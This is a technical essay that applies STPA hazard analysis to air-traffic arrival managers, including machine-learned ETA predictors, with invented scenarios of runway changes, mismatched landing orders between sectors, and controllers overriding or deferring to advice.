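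Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence by purpose. A controller makes decisions to achieve a goal and watches the results, whereas a sensor can trigger a response without serving any goal. They describe air traffic control as a whole as controlling throughput and safety. An arrival manager's target times serve throughput. The software computes them to achieve a landing rate, compares them with the radar picture and revises them. The times also carry some authority in US centres, where controllers must meet them to within a minute.

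Either way of modelling the tool hides something from the analyst. Analysts who treat it only as an information source never ask what happens when it gives its sequence in the wrong situation. They consider the sequence only later, as possibly faulty feedback to each human controller separately. Leveson and Thomas think such mislabelling does little harm, because a missing command drawn as feedback will reappear as missing feedback in the search for causes. Their argument is convincing for a message that fails to arrive, but less so for a sequence that looks harmless to each person who receives it and brings two aircraft together at the merge point.

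If the analysis models the tool as a controller, the analyst may start to see departures from its advice as faults. The results would then list an air traffic controller's refusal of an overtaking manoeuvre as a command "not carried out", although the refusal kept the aircraft apart. Leveson and Thomas say that people may disregard a command for good reason, but an analyst can easily forget this when the diagram places the software above the humans.

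Treating some outputs as control actions and others as information avoids most of the difficulty. The analysis below treats the arrival order and target times as control actions, because they are meant to change what aircraft do, and ETAs as information. Humans may also respond unsafely, by following bad advice or rejecting good advice, and those responses need a separate analysis.

### Orders and target times that lead to a hazard

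A complete description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the way the action goes wrong, the action itself, the situation, and the hazard it could lead to. The arrival manager is the controller in every row below.

| How it goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Publishes no new order after an aircraft has broken off its landing and needs another place in the queue | Separation, fuel, overload |
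| Not given | Publishes no new target times after the runway has closed | Fuel, overload |
| Given | Publishes a target time that the aircraft cannot meet at any speed and on any route still open to it | Separation, overload |
| Given | Publishes target times closer together than the wake minimum for that pair | Separation |
| Given | Publishes a gap between two landings that is too short for the take-off planned in it | Runway |
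| Given | Moves an aircraft back in the order when it has no fuel for the extra delay | Fuel |
| Too early | Publishes target times while the landing direction for that hour is still undecided | Fuel, overload |
| Too late | Publishes a new order when the aircraft are too close to the merge point to change places | Separation, overload |
| Kept too long | Leaves an order on the screen after its radar or flight-plan data have stopped | Separation, overload |
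| Ended too soon | Removes an aircraft from the display while it is still on final approach | Runway |

Several rows describe advice that a competent controller would probably catch. They stay in the table because STPA is a worst-case analysis, and Leveson and Thomas do not let an analyst drop an entry just because a safeguard exists. The controller may be busy, or may be relying on the same faulty data.

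The most ordinary case is a go-around, when an aircraft breaks off its landing. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists such flights among those that disrupt an arrival sequence, along with test flights and flights that join late. In a full queue with 90-second gaps, one returning aircraft delays every aircraft behind it by 90 seconds. If the en-route controllers' screens still show the old times, the controllers keep delivering aircraft at those times, and approach control receives one more aircraft than it has places for. Approach control then has to find room at low level, where space is tightest, for an aircraft that has already used fuel on one approach.

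An arrival management tool can publish a time that an aircraft cannot meet. In the Reims trial, en-route controllers had to absorb up to three minutes of delay, starting 210 nautical miles before they handed the flight over, and the tool advised slowing by at most Mach 0.04. In still air, an aircraft covers that distance in roughly 27.5 minutes at Mach 0.80 and 29 minutes at Mach 0.76. Slowing down therefore absorbs about a minute and a half, only half of the maximum delay, though a headwind would increase the figure. London had holding stacks to absorb the rest. Where approach control has little room to hold or turn aircraft, the remaining ninety seconds amounts to a whole landing slot.

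An old order left on the screen is in effect a command that lasts too long. Strictly, only a continuing action can last too long, and publishing an order takes an instant, but controllers go on using the order while it stays visible. In the Reims trial, London sent new delay figures about every 20 seconds. If these updates stop and the screen keeps the last values, it looks the same as it would if the queue had settled. Five minutes after the last update, an aircraft flying at 420 knots has travelled 35 nautical miles, and the runway may have closed.

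Target times can also be issued too early. When arrival planning starts an hour before landing, the SESAR Joint Undertaking wants the airport's runway plan to be stable that far ahead too. It warns that without such a plan, actions taken at long range may be futile. It singles out fog as a problem because its clearing time is hard to predict. If the landing rate changes, an aircraft that slowed down en route to match the old rate was delayed unnecessarily. This becomes dangerous when many aircraft have slowed down and all need new times at once.

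A correct order can also fail to reach the person who has to act on it. The same operating concept discusses sending target times straight to the cockpit by data link, and notes that the sender would have no guarantee the message arrived. STPA treats this as a safe command that was not carried out properly, so it belongs with the causes rather than in the table.

Nothing in the table depends on machine learning. A gap that is too small for the wake is equally dangerous whether a physics equation or a trained model produced it. Machine learning matters when the analyst asks how the software could publish an unsafe advisory.

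### The runway changes direction at ten o'clock

The following loss scenario is hypothetical. An airport has one runway. Because the wind is changing, aircraft land towards the west until 10:00 and towards the east after that. Arrivals alternate between aircraft from the east and aircraft from the west. When aircraft land towards the west, an aircraft from the east flies almost straight in, while one from the west has to pass the airport and turn back, which takes four minutes longer. When they land towards the east, aircraft from the east have the longer route.

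Like the prototype at Alicante, the arrival manager has two ETA models, one for each landing direction. A software selector loads the model that matches the direction in use. At 9:40 the sequence manager enters the coming change of direction. The scheduling software stores it and leaves a pause in landings after 10:00. The selector checks only the direction in use, which is still west, so it keeps the westward model running. Until 10:00, the tool therefore predicts every flight as if it will land towards the west, including those that will land towards the east.

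For two of these flights, aircraft W from the west and aircraft E from the east, the results are as follows.

| | Aircraft W | Aircraft E |
|---|---|---|
| ETA on the display | 10:14:00 | 10:06:30 |
| Landing time if nobody intervenes | 10:10:00 | 10:10:30 |

The display puts E first after the pause and W sixth, with 90 seconds between consecutive aircraft. Suppose the target times equal the ETAs, so neither aircraft needs to lose time. Two en-route controllers, on opposite sides of the airport, read "zero" and leave their aircraft alone. Nothing in either controller's sector gives them reason to doubt the figure. The approach controller accepts both aircraft and expects four others to land between them.

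All the crews fly the correct route for the new direction. E passes the airport and turns back towards the runway at about 10:06, just as W arrives straight in on the same final approach. They are 30 seconds apart, which is one and a half nautical miles at 180 knots. If the two streams alternate and every controller applies the displayed delay, each later aircraft from the west will also have one from the east 30 seconds behind it, followed by a gap of 150 seconds. The average gap is still 90 seconds, so anyone who checks only the landing rate will miss the problem.

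At 10:00 the selector switches to the eastward model, and the ETAs become correct. But if the tool freezes the order 15 minutes before each target time, it has already frozen W and E in the wrong order. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, tools that stop reordering at a horizon still recalculate their advisories beyond it. W must therefore suddenly lose four minutes and E must gain four, which is impossible so close to landing.

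The controller could spot the mistake from that impossible figure, if the display shows it. In the Reims trial, the tool changed any negative en-route delay to zero and gave no speed advice. A display with the same rule would show E as exactly on time. If the approach controller then delays W by the four minutes shown, W moves clear of E but lands 30 seconds behind the next aircraft from the east. The right response is to delay E by one minute, but nothing on the screen indicates this.

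Every part of the software met its specification. The selector received correct and timely information about the landing direction, but its rule used the current direction when the prediction needed the direction in which each aircraft would land. Separate accuracy tests would not have exposed the mistake, because developers test each model on flights that landed in that model's direction. Controllers could not check for it either, because the display did not show which model produced the ETAs. In STPA's terms, the arrival manager published target times for the wrong landing direction because of a flawed rule, and the controllers' mental models were wrong because they had no feedback to correct them.

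Several defences remain. The approach controller has both aircraft on radar, knows that the landing direction has changed, and has probably noticed that two earlier aircraft from the west arrived four minutes ahead of plan. An experienced controller would very likely see the conflict and turn E a little wider. But a runway change is a busy time, and a new pair arrives every three minutes. In the London procedure, a supervisor responds to unusual events, such as the loss of a runway, by agreeing a plan with the en-route supervisors, who may stop following the tool altogether. A routine change of direction might not seem unusual. The remaining defences are the automatic conflict alert on the radar screen and the collision-avoidance equipment on board, which act only when the aircraft are already close.

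### Looking for causes in the training and the operating limits

An analyst can find this scenario with ordinary STPA, because flawed rules and wrong process models are among its standard causes, but still has to think to ask which model is running and what justifies running it. Adaptations of STPA for learned and self-adapting systems mostly consist of questions like these and extra loops in the control structure that the questions refer to.

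Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, deal with systems that change their own behaviour while running. They divide such a system into a part that performs its task and a part that reconfigures the first, and analyse both. In the runway example, the ETA model and the scheduler perform the task, and the selector reconfigures them. An analyst who drew the arrival manager as a single box would have no place to record the information the selector has.

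They then classify each change by how much its designers could prove beforehand:

- Type 0: the change does not affect any safety-critical function.
- Type I: the system picks from a fixed set of options, all of them safe in any conditions.
- Type II: the system picks from a fixed set of options, each safe only in certain conditions.
- Type III: nobody can list the options or prove them safe in advance, so the system has to check each one while running.

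Switching between two ETA models is a Type II change, since each model is sound only for its own landing direction. A tool that retrained itself every night on the day's traffic would be making a Type III change. A Type 0 change, such as running a new model in the background for comparison with its output hidden from controllers, also carries some risk. Diemert and Weber point out that even a monitoring function can take computing time away from a critical task.

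For Type II, Diemert and Weber mainly ask whether the system could miss a change in its surroundings, or record it late or wrongly, and so pick an option whose conditions no longer hold. In one of their test cases, a water heater chooses its control settings based on water flow. If the flow reading is late, the heater picks the wrong settings and overheats. The runway example is nearly the same, but the selector's reading was neither late nor missing, so an analyst who asked only about those two faults would have cleared the selector. Diemert and Weber also ask whether the system's stored knowledge is incomplete or inconsistent. Asking this would expose the fault if the analyst compared the landing direction stored in the scheduler with the one the selector uses.

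The same reasoning applies to operating limits, the conditions under which developers have shown that a model works. For an ETA model, these could include the landing direction, a range of winds, certain aircraft types and a range of traffic levels. Once the limits are written into the control structure, the analyst has to ask what feedback would show whether the arrival manager is still within them. The landing direction is easy to look up, but it is much harder to determine whether today's wind at 20,000 feet falls within the conditions the model was trained on. Without such feedback, the tool will keep publishing target times when it is outside its limits.

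Diemert and Weber applied their method to the water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, and found 8, 29 and 45 unsafe control actions respectively. This shows that the method can be carried out, but they did not test whether two analysts would get the same results or whether the method finds more than ordinary STPA does.

To find out why a model is poor, the analyst has to look at how people built it, because neither the selector nor the operating limits explain this. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Self-driving road vehicles were the most common subject, and the list included no air traffic control tools. Only two papers covered development as well as operation. Qi and colleagues regard this as a serious omission, because the root cause of a bad output may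 lie in the model's data, training or design, and nobody would find it there by watching the system operate.

DeepSTPA extends STPA with control loops for four stages: preparing the data, training the model, evaluating it and putting it into service. It treats developers as controllers whose actions can be unsafe. In the main example, a developer writes an incomplete reward function for an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and error, leaving out a secondary goal.

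The method transfers easily to an arrival manager. At an airport where the wind is nearly always from the west, a developer might train the eastward model on only a few dozen days a year, making it weakest on the days when controllers are least used to the traffic pattern. Another developer might discard aborted landings as outliers. An evaluator might accept both models based on a single average error for the year, which the few eastward days hardly affect. Each is a decision by an identifiable person in a known situation, and each leads to a row in the table of unsafe orders and target times. This link is probably the most useful thing the adaptations offer for a learned component.

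DeepSTPA also analyses each layer of the model. In the braking example, one unsafe control action is a filter that is too large, which makes the neural network extract too little from its input. Under Leveson and Thomas's definitions, the filter's size would count as a cause instead, because it is a property of the design and not a command given in a particular situation. The layer analysis also requires a neural network, and the Alicante assistant's predictor is a collection of decision trees, which has no layers.

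Qi and colleagues, who developed DeepSTPA, compared it with an earlier STPA of an emergency brake. They rated their own results "comprehensive" and the earlier ones "partial", but rated their method's cost and difficulty as high and ordinary STPA's as low. These ratings were not independently checked. An analyst with limited time could reasonably adopt DeepSTPA's loops for data, training and evaluation and leave the layers to the network's designers.

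## How can en-route and approach controllers end up working to different orders?

When the arrival manager publishes a new order, some control rooms may still display the old one for a time. Even if the new order was correct when published, it can bring two aircraft too close together if only some of the controllers are using it. The worked cases below again use invented figures.

### Two lists for one merge point

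Aircraft A and B are heading for the same merge point through different en-route sectors, and they need to pass it 90 seconds apart. The arrival manager predicts A for 12:00:00 and B for 12:00:50, so it delays B until 12:01:30. Then A meets a stronger headwind than forecast, and its ETA slips to 12:01:00. B can now go first without any delay, so the arrival manager publishes a second list.

| | A's target time | A's time to lose | B's target time | B's time to lose |
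|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 12:00:00 | 0 s | 12:01:30 | 40 s |
| List 2 | 12:02:20 | 80 s | 12:00:50 | 0 s |

Suppose list 2 reaches B's controller but not A's. A's controller sees a zero and leaves A alone. B's controller sees that B no longer has to lose 40 seconds and lets it fly on at normal speed. B reaches the merge point at 12:00:50 and A follows 10 seconds later, although both controllers followed the advice on their screens.

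In the reverse case, only A's controller has list 2, and both aircraft slow down. B arrives at 12:01:30 and A at 12:02:20, 50 seconds apart.

| A's sector uses | B's sector uses | A arrives | B arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | List 2 | 12:01:00 | 12:00:50 | 10 s |
| List 2 | List 1 | 12:02:20 | 12:01:30 | 50 s |
| List 1 | List 1 | 12:01:00 | 12:01:30 | 30 s |
| List 2 | List 2 | 12:02:20 | 12:00:50 | 90 s |

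Sharing a list doesn't help if the list is out of date. If both sectors have list 1, the controllers agree that A goes first, but A is running a minute late, so delaying B by 40 seconds no longer leaves enough room behind it.

At 240 knots, an aircraft covers about 0.7 nautical miles in 10 seconds and 3.3 in 50 seconds. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D05* (2015), a safety assessment of arrival management for neighbouring airports, uses radar minima of 3 miles in terminal airspace and 5 or 10 en route. The 10-second case is therefore a loss of separation. The 50-second case would just satisfy the terminal minimum, but Itoh and colleagues give the older scheme's wake distances as 4, 5 and 6 miles, so A would be too close if B were a heavy aircraft.

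If the merge point lies in approach airspace, the approach controller can still correct the spacing in either case. In the 10-second case, A has to lose another 80 seconds. Slowing it from 240 to 190 knots achieves almost all of this if approach takes control 20 miles before the merge point, but only about 20 seconds if 5 miles remain. With so little distance left, the controller would have to send A on a detour of a little over 5 miles, or keep the two aircraft at different heights until there is room to space them properly. The 50-second case needs only half as much extra delay. An experienced controller could handle one such pair without much trouble, but several in a row would be harder because approach would have only a few miles to absorb delay that the en-route sectors had a hundred miles or more to absorb.

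The SESAR Joint Undertaking treats the en-route unit's failure to deliver the planned sequence to approach as a hazard in its own right. It lists the effect as multiple and frequent conflicts in the approach sectors.

### Late updates and half-finished delays

In the SESAR model, the arrival manager at the destination sends its advice over a data link to the upstream centre, whose flight-data system shows it to the controller. Some upstream units can receive data but not send it, so the software at the destination may have no record of which list their controllers are looking at.

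A short transmission lag can matter even when aircraft are half an hour from landing, because a controller needs much longer to carry out a delay than the network takes to transmit it. At the speed reduction the Reims controllers could use, B would have to fly slowly for about 13 minutes to lose its 40 seconds.

A new list can therefore arrive while B's controller is still carrying out the old one. Suppose B has lost 10 seconds when its controller receives list 2 and returns B to normal speed. B will now reach the merge point at 12:01:00. If A's controller still has list 1, A will reach it at the same time, which neither list planned. A faster link to B's centre would not necessarily have prevented this, because the conflict comes from changing one aircraft's plan partway through without changing the other's.

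### One order frozen, the other still moving

Two centres can also disagree when both have current information. Suppose the system in A's centre freezes the order 40 minutes before landing and then updates only the times. B's centre gets its order from an arrival manager that keeps reordering aircraft until 15 minutes before landing. When A's ETA slips, A's centre still puts A first, at 12:01:00, and B second, at 12:02:30. B's centre shows list 2, with B first. Each controller sees that the other sector's aircraft has to wait, so neither delays their own, and the aircraft arrive 10 seconds apart.

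Either order would have worked if everyone had used it. In the frozen order, B would have lost 100 seconds and followed A by 90 seconds. In list 2, A would have lost 80 seconds and followed B by 90 seconds.

National borders make such differences likely. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects that problems in connecting systems across a border can leave an arrival manager with a horizon that reaches farther in one direction than in another. It also distinguishes the point where a flight enters the order from the later point where its controller begins to see advice. Between the two, the aircraft has a place in the queue that its controller does not know about.

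### Changes made by hand

If the sequence manager enters a swap in the software, the software distributes it like any other update. If the manager only arranges the swap with one sector by telephone, the software keeps sending the old order to everyone else. A controller may also deliberately deviate from the order, which likewise leaves neighbouring controllers working to the old one.

Kupfer, Mercer and colleagues, in *Evaluation of an Arrival Coordinator Position in a Terminal Metering Environment*, describe how this happened in a NASA simulation of arrivals at Phoenix in September 2013. The scheduler had no learned component. Recently retired controllers with an average of 26 years of experience worked the traffic, and an arrival coordinator did the sequence manager's job.

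In the eight one-hour runs that Kupfer and colleagues analysed, the coordinator's actions caused 104 changes to frozen target times. Ninety-two of these came in the four runs that included small aircraft from nearby airports. The scheduler did not have these aircraft's routes and produced unreliable times for them. The coordinator took many of these flights out of the schedule, looked for gaps by eye, and told the controllers where to put each one, so the screens showed only part of the landing order and he kept the rest in his head.

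In one run, a business jet coming from the north-east had to cross over and land on the southern runway, behind one of the unscheduled flights. The controller for that runway asked where the jet was going and later, when two more aircraft joined the plan, "Who goes behind who?" The coordinator remarked that the north-side controller had no idea what was happening on the south side unless he told her. The controllers and coordinator were in the same room, but a sector in another centre would have had to learn of the plan by telephone or from the screen, which did not show all of it.

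The coordinator gave the software's initial schedule the highest possible rating for workability and reported that the new tools had greatly reduced the amount of coordination with his team. Less coordination means less work, but it also removes conversations in which somebody might notice a mismatch. The simulation shows that experienced people can lose track of the order while the scheduling software is working and they have confidence in it. Because it was a simulation with a single coordinator, it cannot show how often such confusion occurs in live traffic.

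### Two predictors, or two airports

Controllers can also receive different orders because their software made different predictions. The SESAR Joint Undertaking allows an arrival manager either to take its trajectory predictions from the centre's flight-data system or to calculate its own, so one centre may hold two ETAs for the same flight. With learned models, two centres may also run different versions of the same model, perhaps because only one has installed the latest retrained version.

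Suppose one version puts B 20 seconds ahead of A, and a second version's estimate of that gap differs from the first's by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. The second version will then put A ahead in about one case in four. Both versions could still be equally accurate on average, because developers compare each with actual landing times and not with the other. A test of their average errors would therefore not reveal how often they disagree about the order.

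Neighbouring airports create a similar problem even when predictions are perfect. In one of the SESAR assessment's examples, Düsseldorf and Cologne each have their own arrival manager, which normally ignores traffic bound for the other airport, although both streams may cross in one small en-route sector. The SESAR design adds a "Center Manager", which spaces the combined traffic through that sector. Controllers farther upstream see only the larger of each aircraft's two delays, one for the sector and one for the runway. In sectors that do not serve both airports, controllers see only the runway delay.

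Suppose aircraft P needs a 60-second delay to fit the runway plan but a 150-second delay to fit the shared sector, and its controller sees the 150-second figure. Aircraft Q is 90 seconds behind P in the plan for the same runway and comes through a sector that serves only that airport. P's extra 90 seconds of delay put it in Q's place. The SESAR design requires the Center Manager to send its results back to each arrival manager, which can then move Q. Until Q's controller receives the new time, the two controllers are working to times that put both aircraft in the same runway slot.

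### Actions that are unsafe only together

Ordinary STPA examines one command from one controller at a time. In the freeze-horizon case, this makes it hard to say which controller acted unsafely. Leaving A alone is right if B is losing 100 seconds and dangerous if it is not. The gap at the merge point depends on both decisions:

| | B keeps its speed | B loses 100 s |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its speed** | 10 s | 90 s |
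| **A loses 80 s** | 90 s | 10 s |

An analyst could put the other controller's action into the context of an ordinary unsafe control action, but would have to remember to do so. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, propose listing the combinations systematically. They first consider who gives and who withholds each command, then which command starts or ends before another. For A and B, this yields three unsafe combinations, all leading to the separation hazard:

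- A's controller does not delay A and B's controller does not delay B, when the two would reach the merge point less than 90 seconds apart.
- Both controllers delay their aircraft, when the delays bring them to the merge point less than 90 seconds apart.
- B's controller stops delaying B before A's controller starts delaying A, when A no longer has room to lose the time it needs to lose.

If two controllers can each give or withhold each of two commands, there are 16 possible combinations. For ten aircraft in ten sectors, each either delayed or not, there are 1,024. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore use an algorithm to manage the number of combinations and automate part of the search.

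Kopeikin's MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, develops this into a method called STPA-Teaming, which looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In arrival management, an important transfer is the handover from en-route to approach. An en-route controller may hand over aircraft A expecting approach to absorb the last 40 seconds of delay, while the approach controller believes A has already absorbed it. Applied to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, STPA-Teaming found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed, though a second analysis by any method might also have found some of them.

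Coordination between controllers can be flawed even when every message arrives. Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, adds steps to STPA for examining how interdependent decision-makers coordinate. The analyst works through four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs. Johnson tried the method on plans to fly unmanned aircraft alongside military and civil traffic, and found hazardous situations missing from the official analysis.

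Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, distinguish coordination from communication. For example, both controllers could receive list 2 within a second of each other and still act on different plans, if one switches at once and the other first finishes the delay already under way. An analyst who checked only the data link would find no fault. Pennington and colleagues took 54 hours to build the computer model of one case, an uncrewed aircraft accompanying a crewed one. That seems a reasonable amount of time for a tool that several centres would use for years.

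None of these case studies concerns arrival management, so how much the extensions would add there is a matter of judgement. They would probably add most in the search for unsafe actions, because no single person or system causes the dangerous cases in the table above.

In *Methodology for Deriving Countermeasures for a Hazard in a System*, Takatsuki, Umeda and colleagues (2023) noticed that engineers using STPA tend to look for a remedy inside the controller that made the mistake. They had four engineers draw each scenario as a timeline and ask what could still happen before the cause, before the unsafe action and after it. Each engineer found between 12 and 37 more remedies involving another controller than with STPA alone. Every engineer used both methods on the same scenarios, so practice may explain part of the gain. The systems were a lunar explorer and an automatically docking spacecraft.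 For A and B, a timeline would draw attention to the minutes after both en-route controllers have acted, when an approach controller who realises early enough that the aircraft are not arriving in the planned order can still separate them.

### Is a better order worth another change?

Every change of order gives two sectors another chance to work to different lists, and a fluctuating ETA can cause many changes. Suppose the model predicts B 10 seconds ahead of A on average, but the predicted gap fluctuates with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, independently at each update. A then appears ahead in 16% of updates, and two successive updates give different orders with probability 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%. With an update every 20 seconds, the order changes about eight times in ten minutes. If one centre's screens are always one update behind the other's, the two centres' screens show different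 orders about 27% of the time. Real predictions use nearly the same data from one update to the next, so they probably fluctuate less, but some learned predictors do jump, as seen with the models at Changi.

Most of these changes would save very little time. Suppose two aircraft have ETAs d seconds apart and need a gap of s seconds, where d is smaller than s and nobody is ahead of them. Their total delay is s − d in ETA order and s + d in the opposite order, so the better order saves 2d. For A and B, with ETAs 10 seconds apart, it reduces the total delay from 100 seconds to 80. In a full queue, each aircraft behind them may also save up to 10 seconds. If aircraft ahead are already making both wait, swapping them usually saves nothing in total, as in the earlier three-aircraft example.

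The order is therefore most likely to flip when flipping matters least, except for pairs whose wake categories make one order much better. A simple remedy is for the software to change the order only when the aircraft sequenced second appears more than 20 seconds ahead. This reduces the chance of a change in ten minutes from near certainty to about 4%, but the software sometimes keeps an order that gives the pair up to 40 seconds of extra delay.

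Choosing when to freeze the order is harder. An early freeze gives controllers a stable order to share and time to absorb delay gradually. The SESAR Joint Undertaking estimates that starting arrival management at about 200 miles would remove roughly a tenth of the potential conflicts that controllers have to resolve. This expert estimate applies to a saturated stream and assumes that the early plan lasts long enough to be useful.

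A sequence set early may not last. Itoh and colleagues expect a longer planning range to bring more sequence changes unless the planning methods also change, and they warn that new disturbances can make an early correction useless. Freezing the sequence early prevents these changes but fixes the order while predictions are less accurate. Suppose the standard deviation of the prediction errors falls from 58.5 seconds at 30 minutes before landing to 30 seconds at 15 minutes. By the earlier formula, among pairs with predicted times a minute apart, freezing at 30 minutes leaves almost three times as many in the wrong order as freezing at 15 minutes. Controllers then have to hold back the aircraft in front so that the other can pass, or request a manual swap.

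The Phoenix coordinator tended to keep the schedule stable. He preferred to move one flight at a time, and he used the function that recalculates every flight behind the selected one only twice in eight runs. Those two uses changed the times of 15 other aircraft. He also asked for a way to try out a change before applying it, because each edit immediately moved the markers on the controllers' screens.

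A more accurate learned predictor could help with either goal. Managers could freeze the order earlier at the same risk of error, or keep the old freeze point and let the software keep improving the order until then. Where several centres share the work, the earlier freeze seems better, because avoiding a disagreement at the merge point matters more than saving a few seconds on the runway.

Another approach is to give distant sectors no target times. Sekine, Iwata and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Flow-Based Arrival Management for En Route Airspace*, tested an en-route tool for Tokyo that advises slowing an aircraft when it is too close in time to both of the two aircraft ahead. The tool's speed rules are learned, but people can read them because they come from decision trees, which were fitted to optimised simulated traffic. In simulations with qualified controllers, the tool shortened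 flights by up to 25.6 seconds on average and reduced the number of instructions by up to 20% at peak times. It sets no scheduled times that could go out of date, but it still has to determine which two aircraft are ahead, using ETAs at the merge point. If aircraft A and B swap places in the ETA order, the advice to slow down can move from one to the other.

Neither a freeze nor a margin can preserve the order when runway capacity changes. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, such a change makes the whole existing sequence invalid, and the software builds a new one gradually. Meanwhile, controllers handle the aircraft from the old sequence directly, and validation exercises confirmed that their workload rises sharply. During this period, some aircraft have a place in the new order and others do not, and controllers have less time to ask each other which order they are using.

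## What happens when controllers override the advised order, or defer to it?

Each controller decides whether to follow the advised landing order, even when every sector has the same order on screen. A controller overrides the advice by departing from the advised order or time, and defers to it by following it without an independent check. A developer may see overrides as the problem because they disrupt the plan, while an investigator looking into an accident caused by bad advice may see deference as the problem because someone should have noticed the error.

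In STPA, neither overriding the advised order nor deferring to it is unsafe in itself. For example, the unsafe control action "the approach controller turns B onto final approach when B is less than 90 seconds behind A" is equally dangerous whether the controller thought of it or the software proposed it. Analysts consider the advice later, as one reason why a competent controller might give the instruction.

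### Good and bad advice, followed and rejected

The following table is an illustration. Advice counts as sound if it would keep the aircraft safe when everyone carries it out promptly.

| | The controller follows it | The controller rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound advice** | Hazard: none if the controller acts promptly; separation or runway if the traffic has moved on. The radar shows where the aircraft are now, but the display may not show how long the advice stays valid. | Hazard: separation or overload if neighbouring sectors keep to the advised order; runway if the order left room for a take-off. The controller knows the traffic in the sector but may not know the reason for the advice. |
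| **Unsound advice** | Hazard: separation, runway, fuel or overload, depending on the mistake. The controller can notice an impossible overtaking manoeuvre, but not a model running outside its operating limits. | Hazard: none from the advice itself; separation if another sector still follows it. The controller knows that something is wrong, but not always who else has acted on the advice. |

At the moment of decision, the controller does not know which row applies. Suppose the controller and the software each judge which of two aircraft will arrive first. The software is right with probability a and the controller with probability b, independently of each other. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the controller is

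P(controller right) = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)].

If a controller is right 90% of the time and the software 92%, the controller is right in 44% of their disagreements. That share falls to 16% if the software improves to 98%, even though the controller is no worse, and rises to 79% if an unfamiliar wind reduces the software's accuracy to 70%. The controller should therefore defer to the software on most days and override it on a few, and needs some way to recognise those few. The Alicante assistant, the prototype for tower controllers described earlier, gives no estimate of its own uncertainty. Stroeve and colleagues propose adding one, along with training on the conditions that make its advice less reliable.

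The formula only describes who is more likely to be right about the order, but a controller can often choose an action that is safe whoever is right. If there may not be enough time for a take-off, the tower controller can hold the departure for a minute or two. An approach controller can keep two aircraft at different heights until it is clear which is ahead.

Sometimes the controller also has information that the software lacks. According to Stroeve and colleagues, the Alicante designers had not yet analysed what the assistant would do during a declared fuel emergency or a hijacking. A controller who has just heard a crew declare an emergency should not wait for the advised order to change.

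### Why an unsafe choice can look right

STPA's standard controller diagram is used for both people and machines, so it gives the analyst little help with how people make decisions. *Engineering for Humans* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a joint General Motors and MIT presentation about automated parking, proposed a more detailed version for human controllers. Its three parts are how the person chooses an action, what the person believes, and how new information updates those beliefs. The beliefs cover the current state of the thing being controlled, how it behaves, and its surroundings.

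The analyst starts from an unsafe control action and lists the beliefs that bear on it, then asks how each belief could be wrong, how the person's updating of it could have gone wrong, and why the person might then choose the unsafe action. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, a later paper on the same extension, describe the aim as understanding why unsafe behaviour may seem appropriate at the time. They demonstrate the method on how pilots control pitch when recovering from a stall, with scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

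The extension can be applied to a busy approach controller with two invented decisions, one an override and the other a deference.

In the first scenario, the sequence manager has widened the gap between arrivals F and G to 180 seconds so that the tower can fit in a take-off. The controller sees the gap on the display and, because two landings need only 90 seconds between them, gives G a shortcut that saves 80 seconds.

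In the second case, the display shows arrival J landing 90 seconds behind arrival H, and the controller keeps to that gap. The airline had replaced H's usual aircraft that morning with a heavy one that needs a 120-second gap behind it, but the flight plan still lists the old type.

| | Override: closing the gap ahead of G | Deference: keeping J 90 seconds behind H |
|---|---|---|
| What does the controller believe? | The extra 90 seconds are going to waste. | The software has allowed for H's wake. |
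| How did the belief arise? | Earlier wide gaps were waste, and the display gives no reason for this one. | The gap was right for every earlier pair, and the display shows the old type. |
| Why choose this action? | A queue is building up, and calling the tower takes longer than giving the shortcut. | Checking every aircraft type would take time away from radio calls. |
| Hazard | Runway | Separation |

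Both decisions are reasonable given what the controller believes, and both beliefs come from experience that had been reliable until then. Telling the controller to trust the software more would help with G but do harm with J, and telling the controller to trust it less would do the opposite. Specific remedies would be more useful, such as marking on the display a gap that is meant for a take-off and correcting H's flight plan. The crew of a heavy aircraft normally adds "heavy" to its call sign on first contact with approach, which gives the controller another chance to notice the error, but people easily miss a word they do not expect.

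*Engineering for humans*, France's MIT thesis on the extension, shows that analysts can also use the extension to compare designs by their effect on the operator's behaviour. For example, a display that gave reasons for wide gaps would correct the approach controller's belief about G but not the belief about H. Analysts could learn this from the comparison before anyone built the display.

*A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) applies the extension to the safety pilot of a German research aircraft. It lists what the pilot needs to know, then the flaws in that knowledge that could lead to each unsafe action, and draws recommendations for design, operation and training. Such lists grow quickly, so an analyst studying an arrival manager would probably have to limit the full analysis to a few decisions that controllers make under time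 pressure, such as closing a gap or accepting a late change of order.

### A change that nobody answered

The Alicante assistant shows its order on electronic flight strips, one for each aircraft, numbered by their turn on the runway. When it changes the order, the numbers blink and a magenta box marks the change. The controller has no "accept" or "reject" button. To reject the change, the controller clicks on the aircraft they want to go next and clears it by radio, and the software restores its place. To accept the change, the controller works to the new order. If the controller does nothing, the strips blink for ten seconds and the new order stays.

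A controller who does not respond to the advised order may agree with it, still be considering it, or have been looking out of the window. After ten seconds, the screen looks the same in all three cases.

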